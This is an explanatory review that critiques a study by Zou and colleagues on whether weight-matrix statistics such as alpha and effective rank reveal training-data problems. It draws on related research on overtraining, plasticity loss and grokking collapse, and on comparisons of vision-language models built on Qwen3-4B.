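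Some chance variation comes from estimating alpha. For a power law written with exponent $\beta = \alpha - 1$, *Linear Regression for Power Law Distribution Fitting* (2023) gives the variance of the usual estimate as $\beta^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of values in the tail. The standard deviation of alpha is then

$$\frac{\alpha - 1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 100 eigenvalues in the tail and a true alpha of 5.5, the standard error is 0.45. The estimate would land above 6 about 13% of the time, and the matrix would count as out of range. This is only a rough guide to the error, because the formula assumes independent values and the eigenvalues of one matrix are not independent. But a small number of borderline matrices can produce a gap like D's. If two equivalent runs each have 18 matrices so close to a boundary that they are equally likely to fall on either side, the difference between the two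 counts has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{18/2} = 3$.

*Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) shows that a matrix's size and proportions also bias the estimate of how heavy its tail is. This shouldn't matter much when comparing the same matrix in A and D, since its shape is the same in both. But it makes the total harder to interpret, because the seven kinds of matrix in a layer have different shapes and an alpha of 6 may not mean the same thing for all of them.

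Repeating each condition with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the data, would measure chance variation directly, but Zou and colleagues report no such repeats. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds of ordinary pretraining at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Most runs of the same size behaved alike, and their weight statistics went through the same stages. But in two of the ten runs at the largest size, training loss jumped suddenly and performance dropped. If one of Zou and colleagues' four runs was unusual in this way, nobody could distinguish that from an effect of the data.

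The *PolyPythias* checkpoints are public, so researchers could compute the share of alphas in range for all ten runs at a given size and see how much it varies when the data is equally broad. If it varies by less than one matrix, D's gap deserves more attention. If it varies by five or ten matrices, ordinary variation between runs would be enough to explain the gap.

### The learning rate had a larger effect

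B trained on exactly the same data as A but finished with 39 fewer matrices in range. That difference is 13 times D's gap from A, and far larger than the changes in A's count between its later checkpoints. A developer who knew only that 61% of a model's alphas were in range would have good reason to check the learning rate before blaming the data.

B's low share may still be informative, since B may be a worse model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with up to 2 billion weights under several learning-rate schedules. In one run, the loss stopped falling while the learning rate was constant, then fell again once the rate decayed. B never had a decay phase, so it may have missed this improvement. Zou and colleagues don't report test scores for A and B, which would show whether the lower share reflects a real difference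 in quality.

Change variance also followed the learning rate. B's values were about 1.3 times A's, with the same U-shaped pattern across layers. C and D were nearly identical to A, so a developer watching change variance would not have noticed the repeated or simplified data. Zou and colleagues conclude that change variance is mainly useful for diagnosing the optimiser. This fits the formula, which mostly measures the size of the update. Yet their discussion lists "variance distributions" among the signals that reveal how a model is learning.

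Zou and colleagues claim the opposite for delta effective rank, that it responds much more to data than to optimisation. The obvious check is to compare A with B. If their curves matched while D's differed, that would support the claim, but the plot in the paper shows A, C and D, not B.

The learning rate probably matters here too. Zhang and colleagues divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, which gives the same shares used to compute the effective rank. When they cut the learning rate tenfold partway through training, the shares immediately began to change much less from one step to the next. Smaller changes in the shares usually mean smaller changes in the effective rank, though changes in different shares can cancel out. Zou and colleagues compare checkpoints thousands of steps apart, so the size of the effect could be different in their case, and we can't tell without B.

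Other training settings can affect rank. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each step. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that more weight decay lowers the rank of attention matrices, using a different measure, pseudo-rank. The paper also suggests that the learning-rate schedule may explain a difference in rank between two groups of models. Testing Zou and colleagues' claim about delta effective rank therefore requires more than one comparison, with weight decay and the learning rate each changed separately.

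### What happened inside the layers?

Value projections provide the experiment's best evidence for an effect of data. Zou and colleagues report that the profile of alphas across layers is broadly similar in A and B, despite their different learning rates, while C and D are more uneven. A statistic that responds to data but not to learning rate should produce this pattern. The similarity between A and B also means that most of the matrices B lost from the range must be of other types. The model has only 32 value projections, so they couldn't account for all 39 lost matrices even if every one had left the range.

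The evidence is weak, though. Zou and colleagues compare the profiles by eye and give no number for how uneven each one is. They also ran each condition only once, so a few unusual layers in D could be due to chance.

They also treat the difference between attention and MLP matrices as a sign that narrow data mainly affects attention, but attention matrices may just be less steady. Zhang and colleagues found that singular values vary more in attention layers than in MLP layers during ordinary pretraining, with no change in the data. In many recent models, the value projection is also smaller than the MLP projections, so alpha is fitted to fewer eigenvalues and the result is noisier.

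The main text and the plot caption describe delta effective rank in ways that are hard to reconcile. In the main text, C deviates moderately and recovers substantially, and D is disrupted most sharply in deeper layers. The caption instead reports that in C "pronounced oscillations persist in mid-to-upper layers" at the final step, and that D shows compression in the middle of the network and checkpoints that lie closer together. If the caption is right, C had not recovered on the measure that Zou and colleagues consider most informative about data. The plot also shows an MLP matrix, the up projection, although they say elsewhere that MLP matrices hardly respond to the conditions.

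A real effect of data on weights is quite plausible. Ding (2026), in *Data Predictability Shapes Weibull Weight-Scale Growth in Transformer Training*, found one with a more systematic experiment. Ding continued training a Pythia model with 70 million weights on Wikipedia text, after shuffling the positions of some of the tokens. The shuffled share varied from run to run. Ding then measured $\lambda$, a number that describes the typical size of the weights, and found that its growth followed

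$$\lambda^2 - \lambda_0^2 = C_0(\eta) + C_1(\eta)\,(H_r - H)^{0.59}.$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the starting value and $\eta$ is the learning rate. $H$ measures how uncertain the next token is given only the previous token, and $H_r$ is its value for thoroughly shuffled text. More predictable text therefore produces more growth. Since $H$ depends only on the data, Ding could predict the result before training. For levels of shuffling not used to fit the formula, the predictions were off by 5.7% on average.

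The learning rate had a large effect in this experiment too. When Ding raised it tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, $C_1$ grew about 56 times, from 0.07 to 3.93 (in units of $10^{-4}$). Quite different data can therefore produce the same value of $\lambda$ at different learning rates. The formula also overestimated the growth for computer code, which Ding attributes to code being predictable in a more repetitive way.

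Ding's results don't confirm those of Zou and colleagues. Shuffling tokens damages text far more than simplifying it does, and $\lambda$ measures the size of weights, from which alpha and effective rank can't be inferred. Ding also found the strongest response in the feed-forward matrices, but didn't measure the query, key or value projections, whose weights don't fit the formula for $\lambda$. The design is still a good model for testing weight statistics, because it varies the data by degrees, repeats some runs with other seeds, and tests predictions that could fail.

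### Nobody knows which model was better

Zou and colleagues' abstract says that benchmark-aligned data "improves narrow evaluation metrics" while limiting broader development. The four runs can't support either claim, because the paper reports no benchmark scores or tests of broader ability for A to D. Readers can't tell whether C and D scored higher than A on any benchmark. Even if D's gap in alpha were real, it would be a difference in weights that has no known effect on what the models can do.

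Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether training on simplified text makes a model worse. They had a language model simplify 2 billion tokens of educational web pages, paragraph by paragraph. The simplified text had about half as many distinct words but mostly kept the original meaning. They then trained models with 28 to 500 million weights, one set on the original text and another on the simplified version.

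After fine-tuning on seven language tasks, the two largest models averaged 71.2% when trained on original text and 70.8% when trained on simplified text. Without fine-tuning, the results depended on the test. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the model trained on original text scored 41.0% and the other 34.0%. On a supplementary grammar test, the model trained on simplified text scored higher, 63.8% to 61.9%. Velasco and Roque conclude that simplification does little harm if the model will later be fine-tuned, but can hurt when it must answer from what it has already learned.

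Their models were trained only on simplified text, and on far less of it than Zou and colleagues' D. After the switch, D was trained on about 600 billion tokens of broad data, which is plenty to learn what the simplified half left out. D could easily have ended up about as capable as A, or it could have kept some weakness with rare words, which would support Zou and colleagues' theory. A vocabulary test on the final checkpoint would be an easy way to find out.

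C's repetition may also have been too mild to do much harm. A tenth of the early data is about 60 billion tokens, or 100 tokens for every weight in the model, compared with a common guideline of about 20 for efficient training. Over the whole run, the model saw 2,000 tokens per weight. Earlier research had found that about four passes through the same data were nearly as useful as fresh data. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that models tolerate more repetition as the number of tokens per weight rises. If that finding holds for such a long run, ten passes may not have been especially damaging, and C would then show little about whether a model can recover from harmful repetition.

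Zou and colleagues also conclude that early data has a disproportionate influence on the final model. But they never put the narrow data last, so they can't compare its effect early and late in training. A model that ended on simplified text might well differ from A in more than three matrices. They also didn't train any model on narrow data throughout, which would show how large the effect on its weights could be without the switch.

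The paper lists as limitations that it tested only one model size and design, and that its statistics are indirect measures of how a model learns. It doesn't list the missing test scores or the lack of repeated seeds.

### Removing duplicate prompts

Zou and colleagues do report both weight statistics and test scores for another experiment, on models that handle images as well as text. The training data for such models often repeats the same instruction several times within one example, perhaps in the user's message, the image caption and the metadata. The researchers compared a model trained on data with about 75% duplication to one trained after they had removed all but one copy of each instruction. They left the images and tasks unchanged and kept the dataset about the same size.

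Scores improved in four of the five categories they tested.

| Category | With duplicates | Duplicates removed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tests with images | 56.9 | 58.9 | +2.0 |
| General text tests | 38.4 | 37.1 | −1.3 |
| Business tasks with images | 35.0 | 37.6 | +2.7 |
| Business text tasks | 48.0 | 58.8 | +10.8 |
| Following instructions | 54.2 | 56.2 | +2.1 |

The large gain on business text comes almost entirely from one task, extracting keywords, where the score rose from 17.9 to 59.0. The average change on the other three tasks was only 0.75 points. Zou and colleagues say the biggest gains were on business tasks that require flexible interpretation, but such a large jump on one extraction task could also mean the first model often gave answers in the wrong format. On business tasks with images, one information-extraction test also accounts for over 60% of the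 net gain, and scores fell on four of the ten tests.

The results on general tests with images are more convincing because all nine scores rose, by 0.5 to 4.5 points. Two of the general text scores rose slightly, but a 5.2-point fall on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, pulled the average down. Removing duplicates seems to have helped overall, although it is hard to say by how much without repeated runs.

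In the same comparison, the share of matrices with alpha in range fell from 61.61% to 58.93%, or from 138 to 132 matrices in a model with 224. A developer who used this share to choose between the two datasets would have picked the one that produced lower scores in four of the five categories.

Zou and colleagues call the mismatch "informative rather than contradictory". They think that duplicate prompts disturb a few attention layers, and that a total for the whole model can hide this. The value projections in layers 2, 10 and 27 had alphas of roughly 18 to 22 with duplicates, and lower ones without. This explanation may be right, but they offer it only after seeing that the share had moved the wrong way. Alphas this high are also very imprecise. An alpha of 20 has a standard deviation of about 1.9 if the tail has 100 eigenvalues, and a larger one if it has fewer, as it may well have.

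They also apply a different standard to this difference than to D. Here they treat a change of six matrices as mild and take it as evidence that duplication does not alter how the model learns overall, but in the earlier experiment they took a gap of three as evidence of lasting damage. If six matrices can change without much consequence, so can three.

Delta effective rank hardly differed between the two versions. Zou and colleagues see this as a success, because they believe that duplicate prompts add redundancy without narrowing the range of what the model learns. The result fits that view, but it would fit equally well if delta effective rank were insensitive to this kind of change. They tested only one level of duplication, so they can't tell whether more duplication would have changed the result. Either way, a developer watching delta effective rank during training would have seen no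 sign of a fault worth fixing in the data, although ordinary test scores improved once the researchers fixed it.

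## When have signals inside the network warned before test scores did?

Zou and colleagues' four runs include no known failure, so they can't show whether a weight statistic would have warned of one. Other researchers have kept training networks until performance fell and recorded internal measurements as they did so. A useful warning would appear while test scores still looked fine, early enough for a developer to act, and would not appear in healthy runs.

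Some of these measurements need only the weights, while others require running the network on data, sometimes after adding random noise to its weights. Those that need data aren't parameter-space diagnostics, but they are relevant to the broader idea that a network's internal state can reveal problems that scores miss.

### Collapse after millions of steps

Some small networks first memorise their training examples and only much later do well on new ones, a delay known as grokking. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) kept training such a network for far longer than usual. It had three layers and learned to recognise handwritten digits from 1,000 images. Its test accuracy peaked after about a million steps, then fell to about 50% by ten million, while its training accuracy stayed perfect.

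The two researchers used Martin's WeightWatcher tool to follow alpha in the first two layers, which needs only the weights.

| | 100,000 steps | 1 million steps | 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the network | Has memorised the training images | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy has collapsed |
| Alpha, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Alpha, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

This result matches a prediction of Martin's earlier theory, that an alpha below 2 can be a sign of overfitting. Alpha gave a warning only if it fell below 2 before test accuracy dropped, and the two versions of the paper differ on that timing. In the 2025 version, alpha falls below 2 before and during the drop. The extended version, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), reports the same alphas but places the fall just after the drop. Both versions describe alpha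 as an early warning, but neither states how many training steps of warning it gave.

The 2026 version relies more on another weights-only signal, called a correlation trap. To look for traps, WeightWatcher shuffles the entries of a weight matrix at random. This destroys any pattern in their arrangement, so the eigenvalues should fit the Marchenko–Pastur hump. If an eigenvalue still lies far outside the hump, the weights themselves must have unusual values, typically because a few have become very large. In the collapsed network, one first-layer weight was about −14.8. The strongest direction in that layer looked like a handwritten 8, which suggests that the layer had begun to store particular training images.

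At ten million steps, the first layer had 7.5 traps on average and the second had one. The 2026 paper reports no traps at peak accuracy and says they appeared when the collapse began. A table in the 2025 paper lists one trap in each layer at peak accuracy, but the accompanying text says there were none until the collapse. If the table is correct, the traps were an early warning.

Traps also appeared when Prakash and Martin repeated the experiment with weight decay, even though test accuracy slipped only slightly before levelling off. That network ended with two traps in the first layer and one in the second. A developer who found a trap would therefore not know whether to expect a collapse or a small dip.

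Alpha did worse in their second experiment, in which a small transformer learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The model's test accuracy fell from an average of 97% in its best phase to 68% in the late phase. The mean alpha of its eight matrices rose from 2.02 to 3.89, the opposite of what happened in the digit network. When the model was at its best, four of the matrices had alphas below 2, which supposedly indicates overfitting. After the decline, all eight were between 2 and 6. The share of matrices in that range, which Zou and colleagues track, therefore rose from half to 100% as the model got worse.

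Prakash and Martin suspect that the traps distort the power-law fit, so the late alphas may be unreliable. The traps gave a clearer signal here, since each matrix had none in the best phase and three to seven afterwards.

The digit network was trained on each of its 1,000 images about two million times, since five steps covered the whole set. Language models usually train on most of their pretraining text only a few times, and their developers normally use weight decay, which nearly prevented the collapse. Still, the experiments show that a signal computed only from the weights can detect a failure that training accuracy misses, though an ordinary test set would have revealed it at about the same time.

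### Better base models that fine-tune worse

A test set doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, benchmark scores kept rising up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and about 2% worse on several general benchmarks. It performed roughly as well as a checkpoint trained on half as many tokens.

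Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They didn't find it in a model with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may start later in larger models, or not at all.

To look for a cause, they trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured how much worse each model became at predicting web text. The damage grew steadily with the amount of pretraining, even though the models kept improving when no noise was added. At first the improvement was larger than the extra damage, but eventually more pretraining produced a model that was worse after the noise was added.

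They explain this with a simplified network made of two $d \times d$ weight matrices and no nonlinear function. It learns the features of its task one at a time, from strongest to weakest, with strengths $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2 > \dots$. Learning feature $n$ lowers the loss by $\sigma_n^2$. But noise with standard deviation $\gamma$ now disturbs that feature too, which adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$ to the loss. The loss of the noisy network therefore changes by at least

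$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n.$$

This is positive once $\sigma_n$ is below $2d\gamma^2$. Halving a feature's strength quarters its benefit but only halves its harm, so the weak features learned late in training do more harm than good if the weights change afterwards.

A model's sensitivity to noise in its weights gives information about fine-tuning that the base model's benchmark scores don't. But sensitivity grows gradually from the start of training, so it gives no distinct warning whose lead over test scores could be measured in steps. The point where more pretraining starts to hurt also depends on how much fine-tuning will change the weights. A developer could find that point more directly by fine-tuning a few checkpoints and testing them. Measuring sensitivity requires data anyway, because the noisy model has to predict some text.

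Later research tied part of the problem to the learning rate. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) studied sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upwards around the current weights. For large models, they estimated it by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. In two of the models they studied, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, the learning rate was held constant for most of pretraining and then lowered. Sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once it began to fall.

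In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point, so sharpness gave no early warning there either. The developers also knew when this point would come, since they had chosen the learning rate schedule. But the learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens.

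### Two models with the same loss

The best evidence that scores leave something out comes from an intervention. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from an approximation for how much fine-tuning raises the original pretraining loss. If $\Delta$ is the change in the weights, then

$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa(\Delta),$$

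where $\kappa(\Delta)$ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction of the change. The same amount of movement does less harm where the loss is flatter. The approximation holds only for small changes, and it leaves out the slope of the loss, which should be close to zero after long pretraining.

They pretrained models with 20 to 150 million weights using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours flat regions of the loss. The SAM models had a similar or slightly worse pretraining loss than ordinarily trained models, but they kept more of their pretraining performance when fine-tuned. In one comparison, when both models were fine-tuned on computer code to the same loss, the pretraining loss rose by 0.1 for the SAM model and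 0.5 for the ordinary one.

Watts and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss to test whether SAM helped only by slowing training and so avoiding overtraining. The SAM models still forgot less. They also applied SAM to the final 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion. This cut forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics, and by 40% after storing the weights at 4-bit precision.

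Models with the same loss can therefore behave quite differently later because of their weights. This doesn't yet establish that sharpness is a reliable predictor. The comparison shows that training for flatness helps, but SAM may change other things about a model, and the comparison doesn't show that measuring sharpness can identify the more fragile of two ordinary models. Computing the curvature also requires data, because it is a property of the loss.

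### Networks that stop learning

Fine-tuning can damage what a network already knows, and a network can also lose its plasticity, the ability to learn something new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart. The tasks didn't get harder. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on test images in early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

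In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 classes of image, five at a time. At first it did better than a fresh network trained on the same classes. After about 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. During training, more and more of its units became almost inactive, and the rank of its activations fell, meaning the remaining units gave less varied outputs. Measuring either change requires running images through the network.

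The size of the weights is a simpler signal and can be measured without data. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk by reinforcement learning. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps, then declined, and by 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. The network's weights grew steadily throughout, most of its units went dormant, and its rank dropped.

Steady growth doesn't indicate when to step in, however. A penalty on large weights made the decline less severe, but it also kept the weights so small that the robot couldn't settle on a good way of walking, so small weights would have been a misleading sign of health. In all three experiments, the scores on the current task also showed the decline as it happened. The internal measurements help to explain the failure, but the fact that they changed during the decline doesn't show that they changed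 before it.

Language models can lose plasticity too. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found this loss in models with 5 to 314 million weights, not counting token embeddings. The researchers trained the models on several languages and tested how well they could still learn Vietnamese. Larger models kept their plasticity for longer, though the delay grew more slowly than model size. The loss occurred even when the mix of languages stayed constant, so ordinary pretraining might also cause it if training continues long enough.

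### Rank can mislead in both directions

Falling rank accompanied failure in Dohare and colleagues' experiments, but it can accompany improvement in language models. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues ran 15,000 text sequences through public checkpoints of OLMo and Pythia models and computed the effective rank of their activations. The training loss fell almost continuously, but the rank dropped early, then grew two- to threefold, then fell again. The Pythia models made most of their improvement on trivia questions during this second fall.

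Li and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on two instruction datasets and had a judge model compare the answers. With longer pretraining, effective rank rose and the version tuned on the first dataset won fewer comparisons, 9% instead of 14%. They interpret this as greater sensitivity to the choice of fine-tuning data, in line with overtraining. But longer pretraining changes many things at once, and they describe their findings as mostly correlational.

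A developer can't interpret a rise or fall in rank without already knowing a good deal about the stage of training. Even at the right stage, a high rank doesn't guarantee that a network can learn. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* by constructing networks that have high rank but cannot learn.

One of their examples uses $n$ inputs. The network outputs 0 for all of them and must learn to output 1 for one input and −1 for another. Its activations have effective rank $n - 2$, or 98 out of a possible 100 with 100 inputs. But the hidden units all output zero for the two inputs whose outputs must change, and the final layer's weights are all zero, so the gradient is zero and training changes nothing at any learning rate. A sufficiently wide network with random hidden weights would very probably remove nearly all of the error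 in a single step.

Wang and colleagues built this example to be extreme and don't suggest that real training produces such networks. But it shows that effective rank takes no account of the answers the network has to learn, so researchers can't use it to tell whether the missing directions are the important ones. This is true whether they compute it from activations or from weights.

Optimization readiness combines the size of the gradients on a new task with how consistent they are. In two standard tests, it was more reliable than measures that don't use labels at ranking checkpoints by their ability to learn. In one of these tests, it still worked well with 0.1% of the validation data. However, it requires labelled examples of the new task.

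*Local Redundancy* (2026) proposes a measure that may be more general, based on how well a network can memorise synthetic data, which indicates how many different patterns it could still learn to fit. Over thousands of image tasks, this measure correlated more closely with accuracy on future tasks than effective rank, inactive units or weight norm did, even after accounting for how many tasks the network had already seen. When the researchers used it to choose pretrained checkpoints for new time-series tasks, the chosen checkpoints adapted better than those with the lowest validation loss. The measure picked up something about future learning that validation loss missed, which is close to what a warning signal should do. However, it measures what the network can learn rather than the shape of its weight matrices.

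### The local learning coefficient

Some researchers hope to detect the moment when a network forms a circuit, a group of weights that together carry out a recognisable computation. One candidate is the local learning coefficient, written $\lambda$ (unrelated to the eigenvalues that share the symbol). Consider all the nearby settings of the weights whose loss is within a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the current minimum. Their volume shrinks roughly as

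$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

so a small $\lambda$ means that there are many ways to change the weights with almost no effect on the loss. In practice, researchers estimate it by sampling nearby weights and computing the loss on data.

In 2026 a researcher tested this on a toy network that must pass several features through a two-dimensional bottleneck. In an ideal run, the effective rank of its weight matrix stays at about 1.81 for a while and then jumps to 2.00. Only about a quarter of 20 runs with identical settings showed this clean jump. In those runs, the coefficient was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points.

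The coefficient also changed a lot when there was nothing to detect. When features appeared more often, the network kept two of them and its rank never jumped, yet the coefficient drifted about three times as much as under the standard settings. The coefficient was also late, because it responded to the rank jump, which came long after the features emerged around step 700. A developer using it to watch for new circuits would have had false alarms in some runs and missed when the features emerged in others. This result comes from a very small network, but researchers know what to look for in that network, and they usually don't in a large language model.

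### Describing a network without predicting its performance

Ding makes a more modest claim, offering the Weibull measurements as "state diagnostics rather than performance prediction". The method needs only released weights. It discards the smallest and largest 10% of the absolute values in a matrix and fits a Weibull distribution, a two-parameter curve, to the rest. One parameter, $k$, describes the curve's shape, and the other describes the typical size of the weights. Random Gaussian weights give a $k$ of about 1.20, so a matrix far from that value has probably changed in an unusual way during training.

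Ding treats such a reading as a reason to inspect the matrix. In a Qwen model, the method flagged some early feed-forward layers, which had a second group of unusually small weights. Ding then examined the raw weights of one block and found that many of the small ones belonged to whole channels that training had suppressed. Anyone can confirm this suppression in the published weights, whether or not it makes the model worse.

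Ding has good reason not to predict performance from $k$, because its median for feed-forward matrices barely differed across 12 models. It stayed between 1.186 and 1.204, although the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion weights and from 300 billion to about 36 trillion training tokens. The median is nearly the same for Pythia-70M and Qwen3-8B, so it can't show which is more capable. But comparing $k$ across individual matrices can help a developer decide which of several hundred to inspect first, and an unusual matrix may be worth investigating even if the model's scores look normal.

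## Does a small change in the weights mean shallow learning?

Zou and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from weight statistics than Ding does. They treat spectral inertness, in which the weights move but their effective rank hardly changes, as a sign of limited learning. Their example is AndesVL, a model that reads documents well but does poorly on hard reasoning problems.

### Three models built on Qwen3-4B

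Zou and colleagues compared AndesVL with Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, using the version of each with about 4 billion weights. AndesVL comes from the phone maker OPPO, a competitor of Vivo, where Zou and most of the co-authors work. All three models handle images as well as text and build on Qwen3-4B, a language model from Alibaba. Each comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Thinking version, which can first reason at length.

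The two versions of AndesVL had nearly the same effective rank in every layer. Effective rank differed a lot between the versions of Qwen3-VL and between those of InternVL3.5, rising in some layers and falling in others. Zou and colleagues compared these measurements with the models' benchmark scores.

| Test | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | AndesVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (documents) | 95.3 | 92.4 | 96.0 |
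| ChartQA (charts) | 84.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| MMMU (university-level questions) | 67.4 | 66.6 | 58.0 |
| MMMU-Pro (a harder version) | 53.2 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 73.7 | 77.1 | 73.3 |
| MathVision (competition mathematics) | 51.6 | 54.4 | 27.1 |
| MathVerse (mathematical diagrams) | 46.8 | 61.7 | 34.3 |
| LogicVista (logic) | 53.2 | 56.4 | 41.6 |

AndesVL leads on documents and charts but is far behind on most of the reasoning tests. The other two models reason better, and their effective rank changed more. Zou and colleagues stress that this is only an association, and three models are weak evidence for it. A statistic unrelated to reasoning would have a one-in-three chance of giving AndesVL the lowest value, and they looked at several statistics, which raises the chance that at least one would.

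One of those statistics, the size of the weight change, doesn't fit the pattern. The value projections in InternVL3.5 and AndesVL had both moved about 20% from the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, yet InternVL3.5 scored twice as high on MathVision. InternVL3.5 also beat Qwen3-VL on five of the six reasoning tests in the table, although more than half of Qwen3-VL's layers seemed to have moved about seven times as far.

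Zou and colleagues also mention DynaMath, a mathematics test on which Qwen3-VL scores 65.3 and AndesVL 21.2. These scores may not be comparable, because OPPO reports worst-case accuracy, which requires a model to solve every variant of a question, and Zou and colleagues don't say whether Qwen3-VL's score is also worst-case.

Differences in the models' training could explain the scores without reference to rank. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says the Qwen team trained the whole model on about 2.1 trillion tokens before fine-tuning it. The *AndesVL Technical Report* (2025) gives a figure of 320 billion for OPPO's model. OPPO also lists ChartQA, DocVQA and TextVQA among its fine-tuning datasets, and AndesVL does especially well on the tests of the same names. This supports Zou and colleagues' suspicion that AndesVL's data favoured certain benchmarks, but the overlap can be found from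 the published list of datasets without measuring the weights.

### Two separately trained versions

Zou and colleagues describe the flat reading as the effect of reasoning training on AndesVL. But OPPO trained the Instruct and Thinking versions separately, starting from the corresponding versions of Qwen3, and included long worked reasoning in the Thinking version's pretraining data. The difference in effective rank therefore compares the end points of two training runs, not one model before and after reasoning training.

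The AndesVL scores in the table are for the Instruct version, which did not have the reasoning training in question. On OPPO's eight tests of reasoning and mathematics, the Instruct version averages 42.1, while the Thinking version averages 58.3, slightly above InternVL3.5's 56.9. The Thinking version also scores higher than the Instruct version in each of the other five categories OPPO tested, by 0.3 to 3.3 points.

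So two models with almost the same effective rank in every layer differ by 16 points in reasoning. This is nearly a counterexample to the idea that little change in effective rank means limited learning, but Zou and colleagues plot the comparison only for the up projections, and the rank of other matrices may have changed more. If so, the up projections were a poor place to look for signs of limited learning. In their controlled experiment, MLP matrices, which include the up projections, had responded much less to the training data than attention matrices did.

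The controlled experiment also makes it harder to say which reading should cause concern. In that experiment, Zou and colleagues associated narrow early data with sharper changes in effective rank than in the baseline, but in the released models they associate narrow data with almost no change. Both could be true in different circumstances, but a developer would need to know in advance which one to expect.

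Zou and colleagues see another sign of trouble in AndesVL, a spike in layer 3 of its image encoder, the part that turns pictures into vectors. The spike is in the effective feature number, a spectral measure related to effective rank, and they think it arose during the model's visual training. However, AndesVL's encoder is AIMv2 and Qwen3-VL's is SigLIP 2, and other groups had already trained both. The spike may have been in AIMv2 before OPPO started, and measuring the original encoder would show whether it was.

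### What does a change of 141% mean?

Qwen3-VL is Zou and colleagues' main example of deep change. In layers 2 to 20 of its Instruct version, the value projections differ from those of Qwen3-4B-Base by about 140 to 150%, and their correlation is close to zero. In layers 0, 1 and 21 to 35, they differ by only about 20%. Zou and colleagues treat the large change and the lost correlation as findings that support each other, and call the result "deep reparametrization".

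In fact, one finding follows almost entirely from the other. If a matrix's norm changes by a factor $k$, the earlier formula linking relative change to correlation becomes

$$\frac{\|W_1 - W_0\|_F}{\|W_0\|_F} = \sqrt{1 + k^2 - 2kr}.$$

If the norm stays the same, correlations of 0.98 and zero between the old and new matrices correspond to changes of 20% and 141%. Zou and colleagues report roughly these pairs of values, so their two plots show the same information. Even a change of 150% requires only that the new matrix be uncorrelated with the old one and have a norm 12% larger.

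If Alibaba had trained Qwen3-4B again from a different random start, the second model's weights would probably differ from the first's by about 141%, even if the two models had learned the same things. A difference this large therefore doesn't measure how much a model has learned.

Ordinary training also probably doesn't explain the pattern across layers. The Qwen team trained on 2.1 trillion tokens, which is enough to move the weights a long way, but all the layers could change during that training. A gradual process would be unlikely to leave layer 20 unrelated to the original and layer 21 almost unchanged. The Qwen team does treat the first three layers differently, by adding image features directly to them, but two of those three are among the layers that changed least.

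The Thinking version is even harder to explain. Its value projections differ from those of Qwen3-4B-Base by 140 to 150% in all 36 layers. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the Thinking and Instruct versions share their pretraining and split only in post-training, which included fine-tuning, training on a stronger model's outputs and reinforcement learning. The Instruct version still closely resembles the base model in layers 21 to 35, so the shared pretrained model almost certainly did too. Post-training would then have erased all resemblance in those 15 layers of the Thinking version but preserved it in the Instruct version.

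One possible explanation is that some layers descend from a different checkpoint. The Qwen team says it built the models on "Qwen3 backbones" but doesn't name the exact starting point, so the two versions may have had different histories. But different histories would explain the sharp edge at layer 21 only if someone had combined layers from two models.

The same layers may also have been written in different coordinates. Attention works through several parallel units called heads. Rotating the value projection within each head and applying a matching rotation to the output projection leaves the model's computation unchanged, but each matrix would then have almost no correlation with its original. Zou and colleagues plot relative change and correlation only for the value projections, so their plots can't rule out this explanation or a mistake in matching up the layers.

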